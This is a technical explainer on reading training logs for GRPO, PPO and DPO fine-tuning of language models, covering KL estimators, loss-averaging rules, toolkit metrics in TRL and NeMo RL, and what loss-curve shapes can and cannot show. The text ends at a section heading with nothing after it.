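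The KL estimate rose from 0.00043 in the first entry to around 0.0006 near the end. If the loss had been shown to more decimal places, its curve would have sloped upwards, and someone used to supervised training might have thought the run was failing. The rise reflected only movement away from the reference model. It may overstate even that movement, since most of the estimate was already present after five updates and some of it could be numerical error.

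The forum member also told the user that the model was definitely training, because the gradients weren't zero. Nonzero gradients show that the parameters were changing, but not that the model was improving. The average logged reward was about 1.75 over the first half of the run and 1.70 over the second. The rewards were too noisy for this to be good evidence of decline, but the run is a poor example of a model learning successfully while its loss is near zero.

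The KL term can also fall without any change in the policy. In *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative version of GRPO, the trainer periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. The divergence between them then drops to zero, and the loss drops with it.

### When the KL coefficient is zero

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) explains why many people train reasoning models without the KL penalty, which TRL now omits by default. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so the policy shouldn't stray too far. A program that checks answers doesn't have this limit, and omitting the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need.

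If the forum user had set the coefficient to zero, the loss would not have measured even drift. Under the original GRPO formula, with one update per batch, it would have been zero at every step apart from rounding error. The curve would have looked the same whether the policy was improving or getting worse.

Some current features move the loss away from zero. Many runs use separate software, such as vLLM, to generate responses quickly. Its probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's, even when both use the same parameters. TRL corrects for this by reweighting responses, and by default it discards any response for which the ratio of the two probabilities exceeds 3. Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and advantages of 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the trainer discards the correct response and still divides by four, the other three give a loss of +0.375, although the policy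 hasn't changed.

The starting value also depends on the loss function. In TRL's GRPO trainer, the CISPO loss multiplies the advantage by a log-probability instead of a ratio, so its value needn't be near zero even at the first update. The SAPO loss replaces clipping with a smooth curve that treats positive and negative advantages slightly differently. With TRL's default settings and averaging within each response, the same group of four would start with a SAPO loss of −0.036, but neither this value nor CISPO's measures the quality of the responses.

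### How the averaging rule changes the value

The cancellation also depends on which of TRL's three averaging rules the program uses. The original GRPO formula averages per response. DAPO, a later variant and TRL's current default, averages per token. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), proposed by Liu and colleagues, divides by a constant.

The table uses the same four responses at the first update, with no KL penalty. It gives the loss when the correct response is the shortest of the four and when it is the longest. For Dr. GRPO, the constant is 4,000, which is four responses times a maximum length of 1,000 tokens each.

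| Averaging rule | Correct 100 tokens, wrong 300 each | Correct 300 tokens, wrong 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Per response (original GRPO) | 0 | 0 |
| Per token (DAPO) | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | +0.075 | −0.075 |

In the +0.30 case, the correct response contributes 100 × 1.5 = 150 and the wrong ones contribute 900 × −0.5 = −450, for a total of −300. Dividing by 1,000 tokens and reversing the sign gives +0.30. In the other case, the total is +300 over 600 tokens, so the loss is −0.50.

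The rewards and advantages are the same in both columns. For a single group, the per-token loss at the first update equals minus the covariance between length and advantage, divided by the mean length. The loss is positive when wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and negative when they tend to be shorter. A GRPO loss that drifts from +0.30 to −0.50 under TRL's defaults might therefore mean only that correct answers have become longer than wrong ones.

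The values in the table also depend on how the advantages are scaled. The advantages above are divided by the sample standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5. The population formula, which divides by four instead of three inside the square root, would make every non-zero value about 15% larger. The full Dr. GRPO method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would halve the values in its row to +0.0375 and −0.0375.

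A loss of exactly zero isn't a reason to prefer the original rule. Liu and colleagues point out that the rule gives each token in a long response less weight, so the policy gets a weaker push away from a long wrong answer than from a short one. They argue that this helps explain why wrong answers grow longer during GRPO training, a trend others had often taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance. They also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

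The per-token rule may have its own bias toward longer answers, because longer responses supply more of the total gradient, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 4*. So the averaging rule changes what the model learns as well as the logged loss, and you can't tell from the loss which rule is better.

### Clipping and repeated updates on one batch

When a trainer makes several updates on one batch, the ratios move away from 1 after the first update, and the loss moves away from zero. Lambert points out that this can happen even in a single pass over the batch. If the trainer splits the batch into smaller pieces and updates after each, only the first piece has ratios of exactly 1.

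In the two-answer example, the loss started at zero with a nonzero gradient, and one step raised the better answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.62. On the same batch, the better answer's ratio is now 1.24 and the worse answer's is 0.76. Without clipping, the loss would be −0.24. With ε = 0.2, clipping counts the first ratio as 1.2 and the second as 0.8, so the loss is −0.20. The gradient is now zero because both ratios are past their limits, and moving them further in the same direction doesn't change the loss.

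Clipping removes the gradient once a ratio has passed the limit in the direction that improves the objective, but it still allows corrections when the ratio has moved the wrong way. If the better answer's ratio had fallen to 0.7, the minimum in the formula would be the unclipped value, and the gradient would push the probability back up.

Clipping also limits how low the loss can go. With per-response averaging and no KL penalty, the minimum loss on one batch is −ε times the average absolute advantage. For the group with advantages of 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, that average is 0.75, so with ε = 0.2 the loss can't fall below −0.15. The loss has no upper limit, because the ratio of a response with a negative advantage can grow without bound. This is one source of large spikes.

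Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds for each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, 0.74 with the best KL penalty instead of clipping, and −0.39 with neither. The negative average came from one task on which the version with neither did far worse than a random policy. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the scores don't carry over to language models, but they show that repeated updates can make a policy much worse when nothing limits how far it moves.

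When the trainer makes several updates on each batch, the loss usually follows a sawtooth pattern. It starts near zero, tends to fall a little as the trainer reuses the batch, and returns to near zero when the next batch arrives. A log that averages over these updates shows a small, often negative number.

Published advice on reading this curve is inconsistent. A monitoring table in Lambert's lecture lists a decreasing policy loss as healthy. That makes sense within one batch, but in a GRPO run with one update per batch, the only term that could decrease across batches is a KL penalty, which normally rises. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) advises people to stop watching the trend of the GRPO loss, because it can rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run. This advice fits the formulas better, but one of von Csefalvay's explanations doesn't. It attributes some rising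 losses to good responses whose ratios have passed the clipping limit. Past that limit, their contribution to the loss stops falling, but it doesn't rise.

### PPO's policy loss and total loss

PPO doesn't compute advantages within a group, so they need not sum to zero. At the first update on a batch, its policy loss is minus the average advantage, which depends on how well the value model predicts the rewards. If those predictions are about 0.2 too low on average, the loss starts near −0.2. Many implementations then shift and scale the advantages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch, which brings the loss back to zero if it is averaged per token.

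The averaging rule also varies here. Liu and colleagues use a form of PPO's objective that sums the token terms within each response, but all the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined divide by response length. They suspect the practice came from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

A PPO log may also combine the policy loss with the value model's own loss. Schulman and colleagues define a combined objective which, written as a loss, is

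total loss = policy loss + c₁ · value loss − c₂ · entropy,

where the value loss is the squared error of the value model's predictions, entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. Lambert's version omits the entropy term, halves the squared error and typically sets c₁ between 0.5 and 1.

The value loss can easily be much larger than the other terms. Suppose the policy loss is 0.03, as on the dashboard, and the value model's predictions are off by 2 points of reward. With Lambert's version and c₁ = 0.5, the value term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1, so the total is 1.03. If the error later shrinks to 0.5 points, the value term falls to 0.06 and the total to 0.09. The total has dropped by more than 90%, although the policy loss is still 0.03 and the responses may be no better.

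The total loss also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and the value model's predictions quadruples the value loss but doesn't change advantages that are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. When the policy and the value model share no parameters, as in Schulman and colleagues' robotics experiments, changing c₁ has no effect on the policy's gradient but still raises or lowers the logged total loss.

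## What training toolkits log, rescale and leave out

A PPO log can contain a policy loss, a value loss or a weighted sum of the two, so a reader has to find out what each number is before comparing curves. The same goes for other quantities, such as KL divergence and entropy. Some are not logged by default, and others change scale when someone changes a setting or upgrades a library.

### What TRL records for each method

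Hugging Face documents the metrics for each of TRL's trainers. The table groups them by quantity.

| | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Mean per unmasked token | Mean per pair | Policy loss and value loss, separately | Policy loss, including any KL penalty |
| KL from the reference model | No | No | Yes | Only if the KL coefficient isn't zero |
| Reward | No | Implicit rewards on dataset pairs | Reward model's score, with and without the KL penalty | Mean and spread, in total and for each reward function |
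| Entropy | On dataset text | On dataset text | Two versions, on sampled text | On sampled text |
| Response length | No | No | Count of end-of-text tokens | Mean, minimum, maximum and share cut off |
| Sample responses | No | No | Yes | Not in the metric list |
| Measure of progress | Steps, epochs, tokens | Steps, epochs, tokens | Episodes | Tokens, time per step |

With default settings, only the PPO run on the example dashboard would have a KL curve. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer logs the KL divergence only if the KL coefficient, which is zero by default, is set to something else. The forum user's 2025 run had KL estimates because the default wasn't yet zero.

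The DPO trainer logs no KL divergence and samples no text, so its log can't show how far the policy's own responses have moved. The implicit rewards, the scaled log-ratios from the derivation of DPO, can't replace a KL measurement because they are averaged only over text from the dataset, and those averages can be negative, while a KL divergence is never negative.

The logged DPO margin also needs converting before comparing runs. Hugging Face multiplies the implicit rewards by β, so `rewards/margins` is βΔ, and dividing it by β gives Δ.

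Such figures are worth checking against each other. In the sample DPO log from Thinking Machines, the chosen and rejected rewards are 0.0536 and 0.0322, which differ by about 0.021, but the logged margin is 0.0021, a tenth of that. The loss of 0.684 is consistent only with the larger figure, because an average βΔ of 0.0021 over the same pairs would give a mean loss of at least 0.692. The program may have multiplied the margin by β twice.

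### Misleading names and descriptions

In many PPO implementations, the policy loss starts near zero on every batch, whether the policy is good or bad. The theory therefore doesn't support Hugging Face's description of the logged policy loss as "indicating how well the policy is performing".

PPO's two entropy metrics also measure different things. As Hugging Face points out, the trainer computes `objective/entropy` on sampled responses before it updates the policy, and `policy/entropy_avg` during the updates. The formulas differ too. The first metric adds up the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, while the second is an average per token. For a policy with 0.8 nats of entropy per token and 50-token responses, the first would be about 40 and the second about 0.8. Longer responses would raise the first even if the policy's choices at each token were no more varied.

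PPO logs two KL divergences. `objective/kl` measures the policy's distance from the reference model, whereas `policy/approxkl_avg` measures the change between consecutive policies. The second can stay small throughout a run even if the policy ends up far from the reference model.

In GRPO logs, `completions/clipped_ratio` is the share of responses that hit the length limit before finishing. The metrics that begin with `clip_ratio` concern PPO-style clipping of probability ratios.

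### Metrics that people added after they needed them

lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, kept a public logbook of the Open R1 project's attempt to match one of DeepSeek's reasoning models. The plan at the end of March 2025 was to add two metrics to TRL, the average length of finished responses and the share of responses that hit the length limit, and TRL had both by 4 April. In the meantime, the project's baseline GRPO run had become unstable, with response lengths exploding midway through training, and lewtun called the new metrics "very handy for knowing when a run is going off the rails". GRPO logs from older versions of TRL may lack these metrics.

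The logbook also records a bug in the reward. The program that checked answers couldn't read some reference answers, including plain ones such as "6", and gave a reward of 1 whenever this happened. The reward curve therefore counted some responses as correct without checking them. A list of metrics wouldn't reveal this, so an audit should include reading some responses next to their rewards.

A total reward can hide problems when it combines several components, such as correctness and format. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) recommends looking at the components first when the reward rises but evaluation scores fall. TRL logs each reward function separately. NVIDIA's NeMo RL toolkit logs only the total unless the user adds code, according to the company's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*.

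### How a setting or a library version can rescale a curve

NeMo RL's `token_level_loss` setting switches between averaging per token and averaging per response. NVIDIA warns that changing it rescales the logged loss and KL penalty but not diagnostics such as the entropy estimate. Suppose a batch has a 10-token response with a KL estimate of 0.10 per token and a 1,000-token response with 0.01 per token. Averaging per response gives 0.055, while averaging per token gives 0.011. Someone comparing the two logs might wrongly conclude that one policy had drifted about five times as far as the other.

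Supervised curves can also differ because of an error, which developers have since fixed, in gradient accumulation, a way to train on a large batch when memory is short. The program processes several small batches, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. The result should match training on the whole batch at once, but for years many training programs averaged the small batches' losses without allowing for their different numbers of tokens.

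Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average over all 100 tokens is (20 + 90)/100 = 1.10. The faulty method averages the two batch averages and gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.50.

In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024) of the fine-tuning company Unsloth traced the problem to this averaging, which another researcher had first noticed in 2021. They split a batch of 16 examples into different numbers of smaller batches, and the logged loss was higher with more splits. Their proof that the faulty loss is always higher assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, so that shorter sequences have a higher loss per token. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be lower. If the 10 tokens had averaged 1.0 and the 90 tokens 2.0, the faulty loss would still be 1.50, but the correct loss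 would be 1.90.

The error affected training as well as the log, because the gradients had the same wrong weighting. Daniel and Michael found that the final parameters differed more from those of full-batch training as the number of splits grew, and that their fix reduced the difference by more than a factor of ten. They worked with Hugging Face to correct its trainers in October 2024.

Transformers, the Hugging Face library on which TRL is built, now divides the loss by the number of tokens the model must predict across all the small batches. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains that if a custom loss function doesn't accept this count, the trainer divides by the number of small batches instead. A custom function that already averages over tokens would then bring back the 2024 error.

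Until 2026, the Transformers library divided the loss by a token count that was slightly too high. The count included the first token of each sequence, which contributes no loss because there is nothing before it to predict it from, as Hugging Face's *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* records. With a true loss of 1.20, the old count gives 9 × 1.20/10 = 1.08 for a 10-token text and 1.194 for a 200-token text. Runs that leave the prompt out of the loss would mostly escape this error, because they already ignore the first token.

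Two supervised curves can therefore differ just because the runs used different library versions. Anyone comparing an old run with a new one should check the versions or recompute both losses with the same code.

### Why a logged KL depends on the estimator

Trainers estimate KL divergence from sampled tokens, and they don't all use the same formula. The three common estimators are k1, k2 and k3. With q as the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, they are

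k1 = −log q, k2 = ½(log q)², k3 = q − log q − 1.

The last one is the estimate k in the GRPO loss. In the earlier toy case, the reference model gives "blue" and "grey" a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows what each estimator gives for a single sampled answer and on average. The last column shows the average gradient with respect to z, the difference between the two answers' logits, if the trainer differentiates the estimate directly.

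| Estimator | Sample is "blue" | Sample is "grey" | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 |
| Exact KL | | | 0.193 | 0.222 |

If a small batch contained only "blue", the logged KL would be 0.470 with k1 and 0.095 with k3, for the same policy. With enough "grey" in the batch, k1 would be negative, which doesn't by itself mean there is a bug. Over many samples, k1 and k3 approach the exact value, while k2 stays about 11% too low.

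The choice of estimator can also change the shape of the curve. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) deals with language models that refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its k3 curve had rare, extreme spikes, whereas its k2 curve was smooth. Each estimator also served as the penalty in its own run, and the k3 spikes disrupted training, so they weren't only an artefact of logging.

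### A correct KL value with the wrong gradient

The table's last two columns show that, on average, k1 and k3 have the right value but the wrong gradient, while k2 has the wrong value but the right gradient.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why differentiating a sampled KL estimate can give the wrong gradient. The KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so changing the parameters changes both the log-ratio for each response and how often the policy produces it. Differentiating the estimate on a fixed sample captures only the first effect. With k1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy back toward the reference. With k3, it averages to the gradient of KL(reference‖policy), which is the divergence with the two models swapped.

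PPO usually avoids the problem by subtracting k1 from the reward as a fixed number. The policy-gradient formula then supplies the missing effect, so the average gradient is correct. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that using k2 as a loss gives the same average gradient, provided the responses come from the current policy. It also shows that GRPO's k3 penalty gives the wrong gradient weight. If the policy makes a response 100 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct weight is log 100, or 4.6, but k3 gives 0.99. If the policy makes it one-hundredth as likely, the correct weight is −4.6, but k3 gives −99.

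The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and k3 and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL. The difference was large when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The two distributions start far apart in that case, and the k3 penalty reduced the KL divergence only a little.

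*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used larger KL coefficients, from 0.05 to 1, to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient, and putting k1 in the loss made many runs unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, the usual PPO choice, and with k3 in the loss, the usual GRPO choice. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests with the PPO choice than with the GRPO choice, and 19% higher on science questions unlike its training data. For Llama, the gains were about 16% and 4%. In a smaller test on code reasoning, the run with no KL penalty did best, so the right estimator doesn't guarantee that a penalty will help.

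A reader therefore needs to know both the formula and where the trainer applied it. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in several open-source toolkits. In verl, the user turns on `use_kl_in_reward` and sets `kl_penalty` to "kl". In OpenRLHF, the user leaves `use_kl_loss` off and sets `kl_estimator` to "k1". The toolkits have different names for the same estimator, so their configuration files can look different when the penalties are the same.

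Some methods deliberately separate the reported value from the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an estimator that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. This fixes both columns of the table, but only while the responses come from the current policy. If they come from an older policy, all the sampled estimates are biased unless the trainer reweights them.

### Sampling with a separate inference engine

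TRL corrects by default for the mismatch between the trainer's probabilities and those of a separate inference engine such as vLLM, but NeMo RL leaves this correction off by default. GRPO runs in the two toolkits can therefore compute different losses from the same responses, even with the same data and coefficients.

NeMo RL logs several measures of the mismatch, but Hugging Face's list of GRPO metrics has none. One NeMo RL measure is the average ratio of the trainer's probability for a token to the engine's, which should stay near 1. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average. If one token's log-probability is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the average ratio is 1.005. A second NeMo RL measure ignores the direction of each error and would give 1.105 for the same two tokens.

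KL divergence depends heavily on which distribution comes first. NVIDIA describes a rare token to which the inference engine gave a log-probability of about −5 and the trainer about −15. With the k3 formula, this token contributes about 9 if the engine's distribution comes first and about 22,015 if the trainer's does. Averaged over a million tokens with no other mismatch, those become 0.000009 and 0.022. NVIDIA treats values below 0.001 as acceptable, so this batch passes only if the engine's distribution comes first.

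### Steps, episodes and tokens

TRL's trainers also don't share a common horizontal axis for their curves. The SFT and DPO trainers count optimiser steps, epochs and tokens, while PPO counts episodes, or single sampled responses. Hugging Face's short PPO example runs for 10,000 episodes in batches of 64, which is about 156 batches on one GPU. Plotting its episodes on the same axis as optimiser steps would make this short run look very long.

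Even "step" is ambiguous when a trainer reuses its samples, because it can mean a batch of responses or an update. A GRPO run with four updates per batch makes 400 updates from 100 batches. lewtun found that runs with two or four updates per batch reached the same reward in far fewer steps than runs with one, but were less stable. Whether that saves any time depends on which kind of step is counted and how much of the training time is spent generating text.

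Tokens are closer to a common unit, but the compute per token differs between methods. DPO trains on existing text, while GRPO has to generate its responses token by token before it can train on them. If the policy's responses get longer during training, later steps also take up more of the token axis. For example, if responses average 500 tokens in the first half of a run and 1,000 in the second, the second half takes up two-thirds of the axis (ignoring prompts).

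### Recovering missing measures from checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. With checkpoints from each run, a reader can recompute many of the missing quantities using the same code, prompts and units. To get the KL divergence for a DPO run, for example, the reader would:

1. Choose a set of prompts that none of the runs trained on.
2. Sample responses from each checkpoint at the same temperature.
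3. Compute the next-token probabilities at every position under both the checkpoint and the reference model.
4. Calculate the KL divergence at each position over the whole vocabulary, then average it per token or add it up per response.

The fourth step doesn't use k1, k2 or k3. In the toy case it gives 0.193 whichever answer the policy samples. Outside the toy case, the result still varies with the sampled responses, but less than a single-token estimate does. The same probabilities also give the entropy. A reader can also compute the DPO margin of a PPO or GRPO checkpoint on a set of preference pairs, although neither method's trainer logs it.

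Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and KL(reference‖policy) at several checkpoints, on mathematics and biology questions, to investigate why k1 in the reward had outscored k3 in the loss. Using k3 in the loss gave lower KL and higher entropy than using k1 in the reward. They said that neither result directly explained the difference in scores.

Open R1 stabilised some GRPO runs by replacing the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps. The total distance the policy moves in such a run has to be measured from the original starting model rather than the latest reference.

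Checkpoints can't be used to recover the responses sampled during training, or the rewards, gradient norms and clipping rates for those batches. These are lost unless someone saved them. New responses sampled from the same checkpoint will resemble the old ones but won't explain a particular spike. Hugging Face's PPO settings save a checkpoint every 500 steps by default, so a 400-step run may leave only its final model, which shows how far the policy moved but not when.

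If nobody saved any checkpoints, including the final model, the log is the only record of the run. PPO's log includes a KL curve and, by default, sample responses from ten points in training. DPO's log has the margins on its dataset. A GRPO run with the default KL coefficient leaves no record of how far the policy moved from the reference model.

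## What the shape of a loss curve can and cannot show

When only the logged losses of two runs are available, people are often advised to ignore the values and compare the shapes of the curves. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives this advice for an experiment with four losses, each of which trains a model to respond more consistently. Every run trained on one loss and logged all four. The paper notes beside the plots that the values on the vertical axis are meaningless because each loss has its own scale, and that "the shape of the curves is what is important".

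The advice suits that experiment, which tested whether training on one loss also lowers the others. A falling curve is enough to show this, whatever the scale of the loss. The advice is much less useful for deciding which of two methods learns faster.

### One policy, four curves

Suppose that training raises a policy's margin Δ on a preference pair at a constant rate of 1 nat per step, from 0 to 100 nats. The table gives this policy's loss under DPO and IPO, each with two values of β.

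| Step (and margin) | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 25 | 0.079 | 0.576 | 400 | 625 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.474 | 2,025 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.0006 | 0.387 | 4,900 | 625 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.313 | 9,025 | 2,500 |

The DPO loss at β = 0.1 completes 90% of its fall by about step 26 and then looks flat. At β = 0.01 it reaches the 90% mark around step 87 and is still falling when the run ends. The IPO loss at β = 0.01 falls from 2,500 to 0 at step 50, then rises back to 2,500. At β = 0.1 it reaches 0 at step 5, too early to appear in the table, and then rises to 9,025.

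All four curves describe the same policy, but someone who saw only the plots might conclude that the first run converged quickly, the second was slow, the third learned and then forgot, and the fourth diverged. One method can therefore appear to converge faster only because of its loss function. At step 50, for example, one more nat of margin lowers the β = 0.01 curve nearly six times as much as the β = 0.1 curve.

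In a real run the loss also drives the learning, so the margin wouldn't grow at a constant rate. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) analyses an idealised case with two possible responses and very small steps. In that case, DPO's margin keeps growing but ever more slowly, roughly as (1/β) · log(β²t) at time t, while IPO's margin approaches its target of 1/(2β) exponentially. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, DPO's margin had reached 1,540 by step 2,000, while IPO's hovered around its target of 5. The formulas therefore predict that a DPO curve will level off and an IPO curve will settle early, whichever method gives better responses. The paper also notes that the Adam optimiser changes how fast the margin moves per training step, so the timing of a bend depends partly on the optimiser.

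### Why rescaling the curves doesn't help

Adding a constant to a loss, or multiplying it by a positive constant, changes the axis labels but not the curve's shape. Kruzhilov's rescaled DPO loss is one such transformation. It makes margins easier to read at different values of β, but in the steady-margin example the two rescaled curves still complete 90% of their fall at steps 26 and 87.

Another approach is to divide each loss by its first value. *XTransfer* (2025), a paper on adapting models for human sensing rather than on language models, reports how far each loss has fallen as a percentage of its starting value. The stated aim is "a fair comparison of convergence rates across different loss functions". One loss fell by 28.87%, which the paper describes as 1.79 and 1.87 times faster than two alternatives.

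The percentage by which a loss falls depends on its minimum value. Two published forms of IPO differ only by a constant, so a policy that reaches the target margin exactly can reduce one loss by 50% (from 50 to 25) and the other by 100% (from 25 to 0). For a GRPO run, the percentage is usually undefined because the first loss value is zero.

Rescaling each curve to span 0 to 1 avoids dividing by the first value, but it magnifies small changes. Suppose a GRPO run logs 0.0002, 0.0001, 0.0001, −0.0001 and −0.0002, all of it noise. Rescaling turns these values into 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which looks like steady learning. The unrounded loss in the forum user's GRPO run must have risen from about 0.000017 to 0.000024, and rescaling would make that rise look as large as DPO's fall from 0.693 to 0.

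Rescaling does work under narrow conditions. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of different sizes to predict the next token. They subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from each curve, then divided the result by its value at the end of training. The rescaled curves almost coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, curves for different model sizes differed less than curves for different random seeds for much of the run. The curves no longer matched when the estimate of the lowest achievable loss was badly wrong.

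*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, but only when the models had the same learning-rate schedule, number of training tokens per parameter, and time over which the optimiser averages its updates. The curves of Llama 2 models, which differ in the last two, don't line up. All these curves came from a single objective, so the result doesn't show how to compare DPO and GRPO curves on one plot. It does show that several settings can change a curve's shape even when the loss function stays the same.

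### What a reader can learn from shape

The safest use of a loss curve is to follow one run on fixed data. If a DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50 over the same pairs, the policy has become better at separating chosen from rejected responses on those pairs. The speed of the fall is harder to interpret because, as Qiu and colleagues note, changing the learning rate over time can bend a loss curve in "quite arbitrary ways". In runs by Bergsma and colleagues, the loss dropped late in training, but not when the learning rate stayed constant. A sudden improvement near the end of a supervised run may therefore be due only to the learning-rate schedule.

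Training loss can also be compared with held-out loss if both use the same loss function, β and averaging rule. If a DPO run's training loss falls from 0.50 to 0.20 while its loss on held-out pairs rises from 0.55 to 0.62, the policy is fitting its training pairs in a way that doesn't generalize to new ones. GRPO losses can't be used this way, because the advantages in each group also sum to zero on held-out prompts.

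A sudden break means that something changed, even in a loss whose trend has no meaning. von Csefalvay suggests that anyone who insists on watching a GRPO loss should look only for discontinuities. The break doesn't identify the cause, which could be a faulty batch, a new reference model or a resumed run with different settings. (Telling a real break from an ordinary spike is a matter of noise.)

Two runs of the same method can be compared by the shape of their loss curves if their settings match, including the data, β, batch size, averaging rule, learning-rate schedule and library version. Any difference between the curves then comes from chance or from the one thing the experimenter changed on purpose. In work by Bergsma and colleagues, a larger run drifted away from the curve that smaller runs had followed, which exposed a numerical fault well before the raw loss turned upward.

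### Why a curve goes flat

A plateau has several possible causes, and the loss alone can't separate them. The table lists four, with the metric that does.

| Cause | Typical sign in the log | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has reached the optimum | Preference loss flat at or near its minimum | Margins and held-out loss are flat too, while the learning rate is still high |
| The learning rate has decayed to nothing | Loss flat at any value | The logged learning rate; training from a checkpoint at a higher rate moves the loss again |
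| The loss has saturated | DPO loss flat near 0 | Margins are still rising |
| All the rewards in most groups are equal | GRPO reward flat, loss zero as usual | The share of groups with no spread in their rewards |

If the DPO loss stays at 0.693 throughout training, β may be too small for the model to learn.

The optimal loss needn't be zero. If a fraction ε of the preference labels are wrong, Xu and colleagues calculate that DPO's margin should stop growing at (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε). With β = 0.1 and 10% wrong labels, that is 22 nats, at an average loss of 0.325. In their experiment, the final margin was 1,041 with clean labels and 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. The margin shrinks as more labels are flipped, as predicted, but the margins with flipped labels are about four to five times higher than the formula gives, and they use a fitted constant to account for the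 difference. A reader can expect noisy labels to produce a plateau but can't predict where it will be.

A saturated loss is easy to mistake for one that has reached its optimum. Xu and colleagues repeated one DPO run with four random seeds, and after 1,000 steps the average margins ranged from 152 to 2,219. If every pair had its run's average margin and β were 0.1, the loss would be 0.00000025 for the run with the smallest margin and even closer to zero for the run with the largest. Both would appear as 0.0000 in a log with four decimal places, although one margin is more than fourteen times the other. IPO doesn't saturate in this way, because its loss rises again once the margin passes the target.

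### Groups whose rewards are all equal

In GRPO, a plateau should be read from the reward curve, because the loss may be zero throughout. If all four responses in a group have a reward of 1, the mean is 1 and every response differs from it by 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the trainer either adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero or sets the advantages to zero directly. Either way, all four advantages are 0.

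*ExTra* (2026) proves that when every advantage is 0, the reward part of the loss has zero gradient, so only a KL penalty, if there is one, can change the policy. Each term in the reward part is an advantage multiplied by a probability ratio, clipped or unclipped. If all the advantages are 0, this part of the loss stays at 0 however the parameters change.

Under per-response averaging, a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 also has a loss of 0 at the first update, but its gradient is usually not zero. The two groups look identical on a loss curve, although the policy learns from only one of them. A group with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0, in which every response failed, looks the same too.

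Groups whose rewards all agree become common when questions are very easy or very hard. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the policy answers the question correctly and G is the number of independent responses in the group. For a group of eight, this is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99, so the policy learns less from practising a question as it comes to answer it reliably.

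*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 58.77% of the 16,882 training steps in an ordinary GRPO run produced groups with no spread in their rewards. The run used groups of eight answers to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The paper treats the increase as a sign that the model doesn't outgrow the problem, but the share would also rise if the model were answering more questions correctly in all eight attempts. To tell these apart, a reader would need to know how many groups were all correct and how many were all wrong.

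TRL logs the share of samples in groups whose rewards are all identical as `frac_reward_zero_std`. It also logs `reward_std`, which von Csefalvay recommends as the main measure of how much signal is left within groups. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, however, `reward_std` is computed over the whole batch. If half the groups in a batch are all correct and the other half all wrong, `reward_std` is about 0.5, which suggests there is signal left, but no group has a gradient.

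### A case where more data seemed to hurt

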